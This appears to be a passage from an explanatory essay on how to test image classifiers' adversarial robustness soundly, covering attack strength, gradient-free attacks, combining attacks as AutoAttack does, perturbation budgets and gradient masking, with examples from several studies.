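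The attack also needs enough steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. Athalye and colleagues used 100 to 10,000 steps, while Gui and colleagues used three in their comparison of ShuffleNet with a compressed ResNet. The tester should also tune the attack's settings separately for each network.

At least one attack should work without gradients, and another should use only the predicted class. These attacks should usually succeed less often than gradient attacks, so the tester should look for images on which they succeed and gradient attacks fail. Randomised networks can defeat this check because their changing outputs also disrupt attacks that rely on queries.

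The tester should combine the attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does, counting an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds on it. Rusu and colleagues built ten imitations of their own defence and transferred adversarial examples from each. No single imitation's examples lowered the defence's accuracy below 62%, but combined they lowered it to 51%, because examples from different imitations succeeded on different images.

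The tester should also raise the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero. An attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so if the network still classifies some images correctly at a very large budget, the attack is faulty.

Finally, the comparison should allow for differences in clean accuracy. Rodriguez and colleagues' chest X-ray test passes this check but lacks a gradient-free attack.

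Recent work still follows this advice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 checklist and follows it by using AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) warns against masked gradients, weak attack settings and testing too few kinds of attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) adds that an attack's implementation details can change the result.

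No standard test catches everything. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, lists gradient masking as an open problem and reports that some TRADES settings make networks look more robust than they are. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained their RobustResNets with TRADES but tested them with AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack. AutoAttack also has limits. The block shuffle scored 85.78% against it when the adversarial examples came from the wrong network. The 2019 guidelines describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could pass every item.

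Better attacks can only lower a network's score, so the very low scores that Hesse and colleagues report for SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet V2 are firm evidence that both are fragile. A larger network's lead over them is reliable only if the attacks it withstood were strong.
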